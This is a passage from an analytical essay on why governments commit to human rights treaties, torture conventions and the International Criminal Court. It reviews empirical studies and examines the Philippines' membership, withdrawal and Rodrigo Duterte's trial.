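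The clearest result was that longer-established democracies were more willing to commit, which is the opposite of what lock-in predicts. Countries that had been democratic since the First World War had a coefficient of 1.39, compared with zero for non-democracies. The coefficient was 0.59 for countries democratic since the Second World War or a later independence, and 0.38 for those that had moved in and out of democracy. These are positions on an abstract scale of willingness to commit, so only their order and relative size mean much.

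Her second measure was how widely a country's democracy score had swung since 1945. Volatility should make a currently democratic government more eager to commit, but the estimated effect was 0.01, with a standard error ten times as large. This measure has the fault she found in Moravcsik's coding, because it includes swings that came after the government decided. Her third measure, how much a country's democracy had improved over the previous five years, doesn't have that fault, and its effect was also indistinguishable from zero.

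The best predictor of a state's commitment was the average commitment in its region. Commitment to the Covenant rose with that average in three of the four versions of her analysis, and the same was true of all five other treaties, which cover economic and social rights, racial discrimination, women, children and torture. Left-wing governments made stronger commitments, and countries with English common law made weaker ones. Her results give little support to realist explanations, because a country's size, wealth, foreign aid and borrowing from the International Monetary Fund made no difference.

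Simmons thinks the regional pattern suggests that governments persuade or shame one another, although she grants that she cannot tell from her data whether they act from conviction or concern for their reputation. In *International Regimes for Human Rights*, a review of the field, Hafner-Burton (2012) reports that several later studies also found imitation but disagreed about which treaties it affects and what it means. A government that intends to go on abusing people may sign what its neighbours have signed because doing so attracts less attention than refusing.

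Hill looked at the Covenant in Europe and the Americas only, with a different measure of democracy, and also found no clear peak among new democracies. Many of the governments that ratified it had no democracy to protect from their successors. Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria, Romania and the Soviet Union all ratified under communist rule. El Salvador ratified in 1979, when a mostly military junta held power and a civil war was spreading.

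The effect may still exist in treaties, but weakly. When Hafner-Burton and colleagues analysed UN treaties separately, democratising states still took on about 30 per cent more in sovereignty costs than other states. According to Hafner-Burton's review, the political scientist Todd Landman found that newer democracies such as Albania, Chile and Niger ratified more treaties and attached fewer reservations, which exempt a state from parts of a treaty. A government might do this either to make its promises last or to look sincere.

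### Organisations and courts

To compare very different institutions, Hafner-Burton and colleagues built an index of sovereignty costs from ten yes-or-no questions. These include whether an institution publishes reports on its members' conduct, consults campaigning organisations, admits only democracies, and can expel a violator or rule against it. The League of Arab States scores 2, the UN convention on discrimination against women scores 6, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) scores 8. Each state's figure for a year is the sum of the scores of all the institutions it joined that year.

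A state counted as democratising if, within five years, it had moved from autocracy to a mixed regime or democracy, or from a mixed regime to democracy. Such states were no more likely than others to join a human rights institution in a given year, but the institutions they joined required them to give up roughly twice as much sovereignty. The effect was over 70 per cent for organisations, more than double the figure for treaties. Settled democracies and stable dictatorships hardly differed from each other.

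The direction of this result is more certain than its size. In a model of this kind, the main coefficient, 0.293, would normally mean an increase of about a third, well short of double. The result holds when European Union members are excluded, and when the analysis allows for a state's wealth, its record of repression and the foreign aid it receives. States that received more aid did join more demanding institutions, as the inducement explanation predicts, but aid did not explain the difference democratisation made.

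Hill objects to what the index measures. The sample of human rights organisations includes NATO and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and many of the others do not monitor anybody. The scoring supports his objection, because only one question in ten is about enforcement. The OSCE can therefore reach 8 although it has no court in which a private person can sue her government. A new democracy that joins the OSCE commits later governments to many meetings and reports, but no judge there can rule against them.

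Hill therefore used a simpler outcome, whether and when a state accepted the jurisdiction of a human rights court. Acceptance was optional in Europe until 1998. Since 1969, members of the Organization of American States have been able to accept the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which issues binding judgments under a convention much like the European one. Twenty-one of the thirty-five members had done so when Hill wrote.

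Hill measured democracy with a score that combines ten existing indicators and includes an estimate of its own error. The error estimate matters because the prediction is about states in the middle of the scale, where the more familiar Polity index, used in both of the other studies, is least reliable. He estimates that in both regions the chance of acceptance is practically nil for firm autocracies and rises as democracy improves. At the top of the scale, it dips slightly in Europe and falls steeply in the Americas.

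Several governments in the Americas accepted the court soon after military or authoritarian rule ended. Uruguay did so about seven weeks after an elected president took office, following roughly twelve years of military rule. Chile's first elected government after Pinochet took five months, as did Panama's after the American invasion that removed Manuel Noriega. Argentina took nine months. Guatemala accepted in March 1987, when President Vinicio Cerezo had been in office for a year and the army was resisting his human rights policy. The most consistently democratic countries, including the United States, Canada and Jamaica, ratified the UN Covenant but did not accept the court.

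Increases in democracy over two, three, four or five years all made acceptance in the Americas more likely, and the estimates were statistically distinguishable from zero, unlike those for Europe. Spain, Portugal and Greece accepted the Strasbourg court in 1978 and 1979, four or five years after their dictatorships ended, and Poland and Czechoslovakia accepted it within two years of their first elections after communism. Bulgaria is perhaps the best case for lock-in. The former ruling party won the 1990 election, and Bulgaria accepted the court only in 1992, after its first openly anti-communist prime minister had taken office. But Britain, Belgium, Denmark and several other secure democracies had accepted it too. From 1994 the Council of Europe was also moving to make the court compulsory for every member, so a new democracy that accepted it after that date did so partly as a condition of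 membership.

### Promise and delegation

The studies probably disagree because they measure different things. A government that fears its successors gains very little from a treaty that only records promises, because the successors it fears are the kind that break them. In the earlier model, this means that e, the chance that enforcement works, is close to zero, so joining isn't worthwhile however much the government fears its successors. It may still ratify, since doing so has almost no downside, but only to please voters, keep up with its neighbours or escape criticism. Lock-in should appear only where a government gives somebody else the power to decide cases.

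Hill's comparison of the courts and the Covenant is the best evidence for this. He used the same two regions, the same measure of democracy and nearly the same list of rights for both, and found the lock-in pattern clearly for the courts but hardly at all for the Covenant. Even with his preferred measure of democracy, his results for the Covenant are similar to Simmons's, so his criticisms of the earlier measures cannot fully explain why she found so little. The difference that Hafner-Burton and colleagues found between organisations and treaties also supports this, though they are cautious about it because some treaties set up their own monitoring bodies.

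The record on the Covenant's optional parts partly conflicts with this reading. These parts give the UN committee a limited power to hear cases, so new democracies should have been especially keen to accept them. By 2000 nine states had accepted every optional commitment in Simmons's scale, eight of them long-standing western European democracies and the other Ecuador. Hill cites a 2009 study by Wade Cole that found no link between democratisation and accepting such protocols, and concedes that this is inconsistent with Moravcsik's argument. Hafner-Burton's review, however, counts the same study as evidence for lock-in.

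A defender of the argument can answer that the committee's findings are not binding, so even the full set of options is too weak to restrain anybody. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute unless its supporters say beforehand how much authority a body needs to restrain a government. Moravcsik described the European court as useful mainly for the alarm it raises, and a committee can also raise an alarm by publishing its view of a complaint. If publicity is the main restraint on a would-be autocrat, the gap between the committee and the courts should be smaller than the one Hill found.

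Hill left out the factor that mattered most in Simmons's study, the behaviour of neighbouring states, and this weakens his results. Many Latin American countries became democratic around the same time, and many accepted the court around the same time, so a government might have accepted because its country had just emerged from dictatorship or because Argentina and Uruguay had already accepted. Hill's model includes a time trend and allows each country its own underlying tendency to accept, but neither separates the two explanations.

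The second weakness is that legal tradition could also explain which democracies refused the Inter-American Court. The steady democracies that ratified the Covenant but refused the court were the United States, Canada, the Bahamas, Jamaica and Belize, and all five inherited English common law. Costa Rica, a steady democracy with a civil-law system, accepted the court. Trinidad and Barbados, which are common-law democracies, also accepted, but took twenty-two and thirty-one years to do so. Hill adjusts for legal tradition, but the region has so few secure democracies that the adjustment rests on very few cases. Simmons's explanation of British resistance would fit these refusals about as well as lock-in does.

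Even if both problems were minor, Hill's evidence would not separate lock-in from signalling. He tests them as one theory, "lock-in/signaling", because either motive would lead a new government to prefer a court to a list of promises. His results do show that new democracies treat the two kinds of commitment differently, which is hard to explain if governments accept human rights law simply because they have come to believe in it.

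### Why dictatorships that torture sign a treaty against torture

Of Simmons's six treaties, only the UN Convention against Torture, which came into force in 1987, gave lock-in any statistical support. Democracies whose democratic record had been broken committed themselves slightly more than the oldest democracies, with coefficients of 0.66 and 0.55, though the gap is much smaller than the uncertainty in the second figure. But the convention also attracted dictatorships, apparently the worse ones. By one common measure of torture, no dictatorship free of torture ratified it between 1985 and 1996, while those with occasional torture ratified at a rate of 3.4 per cent a year and those with frequent torture at 5.8 per cent.

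These figures come from Vreeland (2008), *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, which explains them by whether a dictator allows more than one party. Where one man or one party has complete control, people are too frightened to resist, so the police need to torture fewer of them. Such a ruler does not want to weaken that fear, even with a symbolic gesture like signing a treaty. A dictator who permits several parties has made some dissent legal without making its limits clear, so more people overstep them and the police torture more. The legal parties also want concessions, and signing a treaty is a small one.

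Vreeland found more torture in dictatorships that allowed several parties. In 109 dictatorships between 1985 and 1996, torture averaged 3.1 on a five-point scale where several parties were legal and 2.8 where they were not. After allowing for civil war, population, trade and other factors, a dictatorship with little torture one year had a 14 per cent chance of a high level the next if it allowed several parties, and 7 per cent if it did not. In Cameroon the average rose from 2.2 to 4.4 after Paul Biya legalised other parties. Dictatorships without several parties may hide torture better, though Vreeland found no sign that this was systematic. He also reports that multiparty dictatorships were more likely to join the convention. Chile under Pinochet legalised parties and signed the convention in 1987, and Benin, Nepal and Malawi joined within three years of legalising parties.

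In this account, the government's opponents, who may themselves be tortured, want the commitment. They have something like a lock-in motive, as Maxwell Fyfe did in opposition in 1949, but the government signs to win their support.

Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, doubt this, asking why the opposition would demand the convention if it does not restrain dictators. Their explanation is almost the opposite of Vreeland's. They argue that the dictator signs because he intends to break the treaty and wants the opposition to know it.

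Their argument depends on what the convention does to a ruler who falls. Every member state must make torture a crime, and must either extradite a suspected torturer found on its territory or put him on trial. A dictator in office has little to fear from this, but one who has fled abroad may have a great deal to fear. In simplified notation, the payoff to a ruler who signs is

qV − t − (1 − q)P

where V is the value he places on office, t is the effort he puts into repression, q is his chance of surviving and P is the penalty if he falls. More repression raises q, and more effort by the opposition lowers it. A ruler who does not sign avoids the last term.

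A ruler who is sure to survive risks little by signing. If the penalty P for losing power after signing is 10, a ruler with a 90 per cent chance of keeping power expects to lose 1 by signing, and one with an even chance expects to lose 5. The opposition does not know how badly the ruler wants to stay, but it can work out that only a determined ruler would take the risk, so it scales back its efforts. It can draw this inference only if the penalty is moderate, so that the rulers most willing to torture sign and the others do not. Every dictator would sign if the penalty were trivial, and none would if it were enormous.

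Hollyer and Rosendorff tested this on 129 authoritarian regimes between 1985 and 1996. Even before signing, eventual signatories were about 5 percentage points more likely than the others to be in the top two categories of one torture scale, and about 15 points more likely to be in the top category of another. Both differences were borderline statistically significant. The coefficients in their simplest test imply that signatories also had about half the risk of losing power at any given time. Part of that gap could arise because rulers who last longer have more years in which to sign, although Hollyer and Rosendorff report that the result holds in a wide variety of other specifications. They argue that signing helps a ruler stay in power by discouraging his opponents and giving him more reason to cling to office. Their tests cannot separate this effect from the tendency of the most determined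 rulers to sign.

Researchers disagree about whether states that violate human rights are more likely to join human rights treaties. Hafner-Burton's review cites a 2006 study by Goodliffe and Hawkins which found that states that practised torture were no more or less likely to join. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2012), however, state that regimes with a record of violations are more likely to sign and ratify human rights agreements in general.

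If this is right, the earlier model needs a correction for treaties of this kind. In that model, outside enforcement burdens a government while it or its friends hold office, so a dictator signs when he expects to fall. Enforcement under the torture convention burdens a ruler after he has fallen, so the rulers most willing to sign are those who expect to stay in power.

The convention is also hard to classify as either a promise or a delegation. Chile never accepted its complaint procedures, yet British judges ruled that Spain could seek Pinochet's extradition for torture committed after Britain's own ratification in 1988, despite the amnesty he had negotiated at home. Pinochet had signed a treaty with no international court behind it, but it exposed him to the ordinary courts of every other member. Domestic courts can pose a similar threat. A study by Courtenay Conrad, described in Hafner-Burton's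 review, found that dictators were less inclined to join where their own courts were effective. The threat of prosecution abroad is a poor safeguard for a democrat who fears a coup, however. Hollyer and Rosendorff point out that it will not deter a ruler who expects to crush his opponents and remain in power.

Chad's case shows how hard it is to infer a government's motive from its decision to join a treaty. Its president, Idriss Déby, legalised political parties in 1992 and joined the UN Convention Against Torture in 1995, while his forces were torturing people and fighting several armed groups. Vreeland lists Chad among the dictatorships that joined as a concession to newly legalised parties. Hollyer and Rosendorff argue that Déby joined to show his enemies that he would not give way, and they note that several of the armed groups made peace in 1997. Both explanations fit the dates, and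 it might also be that Déby wanted to please foreign donors.

The optional complaint procedures are more informative, because few dictators accepted them. Of the 122 dictatorships that Vreeland observed between 1984 and 1996, 46 signed the convention and 38 ratified it, but only five let the UN's torture committee hear complaints from both individuals and other states. Hungary did so in 1989, when its communist government was on the way out, which fits the lock-in argument. Togo fits it less well, because it accepted the procedures in 1987 under Gnassingbé Eyadéma, who had ruled for twenty years and would rule for eighteen more.

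## The International Criminal Court and the trial of Rodrigo Duterte

A former ruler who broke the torture convention risks prosecution in the ordinary courts of other countries. The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague adds the risk of facing an international prosecutor and international judges. Governments agreed on its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, in 1998, and the treaty came into force on 1 July 2002. Unlike the Strasbourg court, which rules on whether a state has violated somebody's rights, the ICC tries individuals, including presidents, and can imprison them for life.

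A government that fears a murderous successor might find the International Criminal Court more useful than a human rights court, because it threatens the successor personally. The Philippines is a fairly direct test. One president took the country into the court in 2011, and a later one, Rodrigo Duterte, took it out in 2019. On 30 November 2026, the court began trying Duterte for killings that took place while the country was a member.

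### What joining exposes a government to

A member state gives the court jurisdiction over genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Crimes against humanity include murder committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The court can act if the crime happened on the member's territory or one of the member's nationals committed it elsewhere. *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court* (Simmons and Danner, 2010) describes how few loopholes there are. A state cannot attach reservations or decide case by case whether to accept the court. The prosecutor can begin a case without a government's request, although a panel of judges must approve the investigation. Heads of state have no immunity, even if their own constitution grants it.

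A member's main protection is complementarity, a rule that lets the court take a case only if the national authorities are unwilling or unable to investigate it genuinely. A country with honest prosecutors can therefore keep its cases at home, but a government can't block the court with a sham investigation. A member can also leave on one year's notice, though it remains bound by the duties to cooperate that it acquired as a member.

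The court has no police. Johns and Parente (2022) explain in *The Politics of Punishment* that the judges cannot hold a trial without the defendant, so somebody, usually a government, has to arrest him. Investigators also need governments to let them travel, protect witnesses and hand over documents. The chance that enforcement works, e in the earlier model, therefore depends on who controls the police. It is close to zero for a government in office and can be quite high for its opponents. Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto of Kenya were already facing charges when they won the presidency and deputy presidency in 2013. Both cases collapsed while they held office, and prosecutors complained of missing evidence and interference with witnesses.

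### The dispute over who joins

Simmons and Danner think some governments join the court to bind themselves. A government coming out of a civil war may want to convince its opponents that it has given up massacres, but they have no reason to believe this, since it will be tempted again at the next threat. Joining the court makes it riskier for the government to commit atrocities, so its promise is easier to believe.

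This theory predicts that violent autocracies will join the court because they have no other way to make their promises credible. Peaceful democracies will also join, since they expect that none of their nationals will be tried there. Democracies with a recent civil war should hold back, because they can punish crimes in their own courts and their nationals could be prosecuted in The Hague. Simmons and Danner tested this on 189 countries between 1998 and 2007, of which 97 ratified in the years with full data.

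| Type of state | Rate of ratification, where 1 is a non-democracy without a recent civil war |
|---|---|
| Democracy without a recent civil war | 12.6 |
| Non-democracy with a recent civil war | 2.8 |
| Democracy with a recent civil war | 0.37 |

"Democracy" is defined broadly here, covering every country that the organisation Freedom House rated at least partly free. When Simmons and Danner sorted countries by the rule of law instead, the figures for peaceful law-abiding states and violent lawless ones were nearly equal, at 2.6 and 2.7. They also found that ratification by a country's neighbours made no difference, whereas in Simmons's study of UN treaties it was the best predictor. Governments therefore seem to take more care over a treaty that could put their members in prison.

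They also looked for the lock-in motive in its strict sense, a wish to make future governments liable, and found "little evidence" of it. Among states with a recent civil war, those with unstable or transitional regimes were no more likely to ratify than the others. But this test is narrow because it leaves out new democracies that emerged from dictatorship without a war, including several of the Latin American governments that rushed to accept the Inter-American Court.

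Chapman and Chaudoin (2013), in *Ratification Patterns and the International Criminal Court*, dispute the finding about violent autocracies. They agree that democracies with little internal violence are the most likely to join, but find that non-democracies with weak legal systems and a history of political violence, which have the most to fear from prosecution, tend to stay out. In their interpretation, states decide whether to join based on how easy it will be for them to comply.

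The two results are less contradictory than they look. The figure of 2.8 compares violent autocracies with peaceful ones, controlling for factors such as army size and the number of human rights treaties ratified. Violent autocracies can join faster than peaceful ones and still mostly stay out. Similarly, of the 94 states that Johns and Parente class as dictatorships, only 31 had joined by 2018, and the amount of violence in a dictatorship had no detectable effect on whether it joined. The support for self-binding is therefore rather weak, though Johns and Parente measure current violence, which is not the same as a recent civil war.

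Another explanation is that autocrats accept the court because it threatens their rivals' access to foreign money. Hashimoto (2020), in *Autocratic Consent to International Law*, found that between 1998 and 2017, among autocracies but not other states, those that relied more on capital publicly financed by democracies were more likely to accept the court. In Hashimoto's account, a prosecution in The Hague persuades these democracies that the accused is guilty, and they may then refuse to finance a country he governs. A rival plotting a coup therefore risks losing the foreign money if he seizes the presidency. The autocrat runs the same risk in principle, but he can obstruct any case against himself.

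The correlation might exist because donors push dependent states to join, as the inducement explanation holds. But donors could put the same pressure on poor democracies, where Hashimoto found no such correlation. Johns and Parente found no clear effect of foreign aid in general on which dictatorships joined.

### How the court can help a dictator

Johns and Parente note that the torture convention covers only officials and people acting for them, so rebels cannot break it, while the Rome Statute applies to everyone. A ruler who joins the Rome Statute exposes his enemies to prosecution along with himself, and he is much better placed than they are to stay out of court. An essay on OpenGlobalRights adds that rebels have no choice, because they come under the court's jurisdiction when the state they are fighting signs.

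Their model has two players, a ruler and an opponent who may fight him for power. The ruler first decides whether to join. Each side then decides how much violence to use, knowing that more violence improves its chance of holding power but is costly. Joining raises the cost of violence slightly for the ruler and much more for the opponent. The other important assumption is that political competition makes violence more costly for the ruler, because people can expose what he does and sometimes punish it. Political competition here means legal parties, a partly free press, or courts and a legislature with some independence.

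A ruler without competition can repress people easily, so his opponents are already too frightened to fight and the court would do little more to deter them. Competition makes repression harder, and the ruler's opponents know it. He may then accept a further burden on himself if it falls much more heavily on them.

A textbook contest model, simpler than theirs, shows why the level of competition decides the matter. Suppose that each side's chance of holding power equals its share of all the violence used, and that a unit of violence costs the ruler a and the opponent b. If both sides choose the amount that suits them best, the ruler keeps power with probability

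b / (a + b)

Joining the court adds s to the ruler's cost and t to the opponent's, so the probability becomes

(b + t) / (a + b + s + t)

The ruler gains if and only if a/b is greater than s/t, meaning that the burdens the court imposes are divided between the two sides more in his favour than the existing ones are.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 10, s is 1 and t is 4. A secure ruler, for whom a is 2, has an 83 per cent chance of keeping power if he stays out and 82 per cent if he joins, so he stays out. A hard-pressed ruler, for whom a is 10, improves his chance from 50 to 56 per cent by joining. Joining reduces total violence in both cases because everyone has more to lose from using it. Johns and Parente draw the same three predictions from their own model: dictators with more competition are more likely to join, violence falls after they join, and those who join are more likely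 to stay in power.

The court's arrest warrants and summonses support the assumption that it is harder on opponents. A government can ask the prosecutor to investigate crimes in its own country (a self-referral). Johns and Parente counted everyone the court had sought for international crimes by the end of 2021 and sorted them by the side they were on at the time of the alleged crimes.

| How the investigation began | On the government's side | Against the government |
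|---|---|---|
| Self-referral, all by dictatorships | 1 | 16 |
| UN Security Council | 9 | 2 |
| Prosecutor's own initiative | 6 | 3 |

The one exception in the first row is Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader. Ange-Félix Patassé, the ruler of the Central African Republic, ratified the Rome Statute in 2001 while facing repeated coup attempts. In 2002 he called in Bemba's troops to defend the capital. François Bozizé overthrew him a few months later and in 2004 asked the court to investigate both Patassé and Bemba. The treaty did not restrain Patassé's successor, who used it against the side that had signed it.

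Bemba had meanwhile become the main rival of Joseph Kabila, the Congolese president, and had forced him into a run-off in 2006. The court issued a warrant 18 months after that vote, and Bemba was in custody a day later. Johns and Parente do not think Bemba was innocent of everything, but other Congolese commanders with worse records stayed free, and none of them had his popular following. The court's appeal judges acquitted him in 2018, after he had spent ten years in custody.

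Governments have several ways to steer an investigation. When the Central African Republic referred itself to the court in 2004 and 2012, it left out the atrocities its own forces had committed between 2005 and 2008. In the case against the Congolese rebel Thomas Lubanga, the court's staff could not travel safely, so they relied on local go-betweens to find witnesses. The judges later found the evidence from at least three of the seven go-betweens unreliable, and at least one of the seven worked for Congolese intelligence. Much of the evidence against Dominic Ongwen, a commander in the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, came from rebel radio messages that the Ugandan security services had intercepted, edited and passed on, while the rebels had no means of recording the army.

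Simmons and Danner had anticipated and rejected this argument. They pointed out that a government can refer only a whole situation, which leaves the prosecutor free to charge the government's own officers, and that it can already punish rebels in domestic courts. They also found that states still fighting a civil war were not especially likely to join, although they should have been if they wanted to use the court against rebels. When Uganda referred the Lord's Resistance Army, the prosecutor said he would look at all crimes in the north. But in 2005 the court announced five warrants, all for leaders of the Lord's Resistance Army rather than Ugandan officials. So although the legal text supports Simmons and Danner, the court's practice supports Johns and Parente.

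### The evidence on joining, violence and survival

Johns and Parente measured competition on a five-point scale of how freely people can pursue alternative policies and leaders. No dictatorship scored above 4. A dictatorship one step higher on the scale was about 2.3 times as likely to join the court in a given year, or about twice as likely after they controlled for wealth, aid, violence and the rule of law. Missing data reduced the test to 22 or 23 decisions to join.

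They also compared countries by the strength of the rebels each government faced. Where the rebels were much weaker than the government, 9.8 per cent of the yearly observations came from states that joined at some point, against 38.4 per cent where the rebels were merely weaker. The figure was 47 per cent where the rebels were at least as strong, but that group has only 17 observations. One long war can also supply many observations. Myanmar, which never joined, accounts for 14 of the total.

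They then looked only at the 31 dictatorships that joined the court, and found less political violence in the years after joining than in the years before. *Dictators and the ICC*, their summary for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, puts the chance of a year with no political violence at 71 per cent before joining and 83 per cent after. Their example is Uganda, where violence dropped sharply between 2002, when it joined, and 2006. But the Lord's Resistance Army moved to Congo at about that time, and Uganda's figures do not include the people it killed there.

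Johns and Parente's best-known result, that dictators were about half as likely to lose office after joining the court as before, is also their weakest. It is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and only when they add control variables. Without these, the estimated reduction is about 14 per cent and could easily be zero. Adding them also removes Bosnia and Herzegovina, which alone had 32 changes of leader, because one measure is missing for it. They advise caution about the result, but note that rulers who join start from a weak position, which should make the effect harder to find. Hashimoto also found that the court's jurisdiction lengthened autocrats' time in office, so the direction of the effect may well be right even if its size is doubtful.

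The Ugandan case departs from the theory in another way. Yoweri Museveni joined the court in June 2002, when he was under pressure to legalise parties, had lost support in the previous year's parliamentary elections and faced a term limit that would have removed him in 2006. These pressures came from voters and politicians, but the court's warrants were for leaders of a rebel army with little prospect of taking power. Museveni later persuaded parliament to abolish the term limit. The court may have helped him against the rebels without doing much about the people most likely to replace him.

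### Lock-in turned against the opposition

Johns and Parente describe a motive that resembles lock-in, because a government accepts an outside body for fear of who might replace it. But the constraint takes effect at a different time. In the earlier model's terms, a government using ordinary lock-in takes p, the chance that a hostile rival governs next, as given and tries to reduce the damage, B. A dictator who joins the ICC tries to reduce p by constraining his opponents now, while they are out of power, so that they never become his successors.

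In the earlier model, dictators refuse to join the court because they would be its first defendants. But a ruler who controls the arrests, the witnesses and the files can expect to escape punishment, at least while he governs. The same calculation might make an autocrat willing to accept an AI enforcer if he expected to control the evidence it received.

If a rival does take power, however, the rival gets control of the police and the files, as Bozizé did. A court that depends on the current government to make arrests cannot protect against a successor who is in office, whether a democrat or a dictator signed the treaty. It can only punish that successor once somebody else governs.

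### The Philippines joins in 2011

The Philippines helped to draft the Rome Statute and signed it in December 2000, but President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo never sent it to the Senate for approval, as the journalist Olea reported. In 2009 the country passed a law making genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity punishable at home. Under Simmons and Danner's coding, the Philippines would almost certainly be a democracy with a recent civil war, since it had fought communist and Muslim insurgents throughout the 1990s. Their theory predicts that such a country will stay out of the court, as the Philippines did for a decade.

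Benigno Aquino III succeeded Arroyo in 2010 and signed the instrument of ratification on 28 February 2011. The Philippine Senate says it consented on 23 August by 17 votes to 1. The country joined the court that November.

There is no clear evidence that Aquino's government joined the court to restrain its successors. Its press release, which Samar News carried as *Philippines ratifies Rome Statute of the ICC* (2011), described ratification as a message to the international community that the government was committed to human rights. The timing also fits a wish to signal abroad, because the foreign ministry had urged the government to send the treaty to the Senate in view of a visit by the court's president in early March. GMA News quoted Senator Miriam Defensor Santiago, who sponsored the treaty, as calling ratification Aquino's first true test before the international community. She added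 that earlier Philippine policy had followed that of the United States, which had not ratified.

The senators who supported the treaty spoke mostly about impunity. Santiago said that joining would strengthen the rule of law against people who had escaped punishment for international crimes. Loren Legarda, who chaired the foreign relations committee, called the Philippines "a thriving and robust democracy" in a statement released by the Philippine Senate (2011), which suggests that she did not fear the next president would be a tyrant. Campaigners also deserve some of the credit. Amnesty International's *Philippines* (2011) mentions more than ten years of lobbying and a petition with over 8,000 signatures.

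These are public statements, and ministers may have had private worries. But a politician who wanted to restrain later presidents would have had little reason to hide it, since restraining tyrants is a respectable aim and the drafters of the European Convention talked about it constantly. Juan Ponce Enrile, the Senate president, came closest to describing what later happened. He cast the only vote against the treaty, objecting that it might "expose Philippine Presidents to all kinds of suits" before a foreign court.

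### Withdrawal, a broken alliance and an arrest

Duterte became president in June 2016, after many years as mayor of the southern city of Davao. He had promised a violent campaign against drugs, and he carried it out. ABC News' *Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives estimates of the death toll ranging from more than 6,000, according to the national police, to 30,000, according to human rights groups.

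In February 2018 the court's prosecutor opened a preliminary examination to decide whether to seek a full investigation. Duterte gave notice of withdrawal the next month, and the withdrawal took effect on 17 March 2019. He did not seek the Senate's consent, although joining had required it.

The Philippines' withdrawal from the court did not end Duterte's liability for what had happened while the country was a member. Under the Rome Statute, withdrawal does not affect any matter the court was already considering when the withdrawal took effect. Judges authorised the full investigation only in September 2021, two and a half years after the Philippines left, and Duterte's lawyers argued that the preliminary examination that preceded it was too early a stage to count. The pre-trial judges rejected this argument in October 2025. A government might still escape the court by leaving before the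 prosecutor has taken any step. Burundi, the first country to leave, nearly raised a similar question in 2017, when judges authorised an investigation there two days before its withdrawal took effect.

For several years this liability made no practical difference. Ferdinand Marcos Jr. won the 2022 election to succeed Duterte, and Duterte's daughter Sara, who ran on a joint ticket with Marcos, won the vice-presidency. Their alliance protected her father. As late as January 2024, Marcos called the court a threat to Philippine sovereignty and said his government would not help its investigators in any way.

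Then the two families fell out. Sara Duterte left the cabinet in June 2024. In November she said she had arranged for someone to kill Marcos if she were killed, and in February 2025 the House of Representatives impeached her. According to the ICC (2026), its judges issued a secret warrant for her father's arrest on 7 March. Four days later, dozens of armed police met him at Manila airport when he flew in from Hong Kong, and on 12 March the government surrendered him to the court.

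Marcos's government said it was responding to a request from Interpol, the international police organisation. It also relied on the 2009 law, which allows Philippine authorities to hand a suspect to an international court. The law predated the country's membership of the treaty. Duterte left it in place when he withdrew the Philippines from the treaty, and it became part of the legal basis for his arrest.

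Marcos refused to help the court in January 2024, but his police arrested Duterte in March 2025. The Rome Statute, the alleged crimes and the country's obligations had not changed in between. The court had by then issued a warrant, which gave the government a specific request to carry out. But a government still allied with the Dutertes could have ignored it, as other governments have ignored warrants for people they wanted to protect.

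### The trial and what it covers

The judges unanimously confirmed the charges on 23 April 2026. The three counts of crimes against humanity cover murders and attempted murders between November 2011 and March 2019. The first concerns Davao, where prosecutors say Duterte founded and led a death squad while he was mayor. The second concerns targeted killings in 2016 and 2017, when he was president, and the third concerns police "clearance operations" between 2016 and 2018. News reports differ on whether the charges list 76 or 84 killings, but prosecutors describe them as a sample.

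Duterte, who is 81, pleaded not guilty when the trial opened. He denies authorising unlawful killings, and his lawyers argue that the deaths do not amount to crimes against humanity. They also said he was too frail to participate fully in his defence, but the judges found him fit for trial on the advice of an expert panel. The prosecution plans to call between 70 and 100 witnesses, so a verdict will take some time. The United States has imposed sanctions on the court and some of its staff, and openly says it wants to dismantle it.

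The period in the charges matches the period of Philippine membership almost exactly. Duterte first became mayor of Davao in 1988, but the court has no jurisdiction over anything that happened there before November 2011. It also cannot try him for killings during his last three years as president, after the withdrawal took effect. Withdrawing therefore protected him from prosecution by the court only for later killings. This locks in enforcement more firmly than a treaty that a hostile successor could cancel retroactively, but a president can still give notice of withdrawal, kill people for a year at some risk of prosecution, and then continue outside the court's jurisdiction.

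Marcos benefits from the same limit. He took office in 2022, more than three years after the Philippines left the court, so nothing he does at home as president falls under its jurisdiction unless the country rejoins or the Security Council refers the matter. He was able to use the court against a rival dynasty without exposing his own government to it. Johns and Parente wrote about dictatorships, but this elected government had an even more one-sided bargain than the dictators in their model, who have to be members.

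### Restraint that came after the killings

The court failed to restrain a successor in office in the Philippines. The country had been a member for more than four years when Duterte took power. A few months later he compared himself to Hitler and said he would be happy to slaughter three million drug addicts, according to ABC News' *Ex-Philippines strongman Rodrigo Duterte pleads not guilty to crimes against humanity* (2026). Either he did not expect the court to reach him, or he did not mind the risk. There might have been more killings without the treaty, but nobody can measure that, and the targeted killings in the charges took place before the prosecutor began to examine the country.

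Moravcsik expected an international court to restrain leaders by raising a public alarm that prompts resistance at home. This did not stop Duterte either. The prosecutor's announcement in 2018 was a clear alarm, but Duterte responded by withdrawing the Philippines from the court, and he remained popular enough for his daughter to win the vice-presidency in 2022.

A court that can act against rulers only after they lose power may also give them a reason to keep it. Johns and Parente note that researchers disagree about whether the ICC shortens or prolongs the rule of leaders who have already committed crimes. Duterte left office on time, perhaps because he expected an allied president and his daughter, the vice president, to protect him. The next leader in his position has seen that such protection may not last and might prefer not to hold an election.

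Aquino's government gained little from ratifying the treaty, even if it did so with a president like Duterte in mind. The treaty did not prevent the killings, and the faction that eventually used it was not Aquino's and did not share his party's enthusiasm for the court. Marcos brought about the clearest case of binding a successor in this episode, whether or not he intended to. If Duterte were awaiting trial in a Philippine prison, an ally who won the 2028 presidential election could replace the prosecutors or pardon him after a conviction, but a Philippine president has no power to pardon a prisoner of the ICC.

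## Greece, Hungary and Poland: later governments under European enforcement

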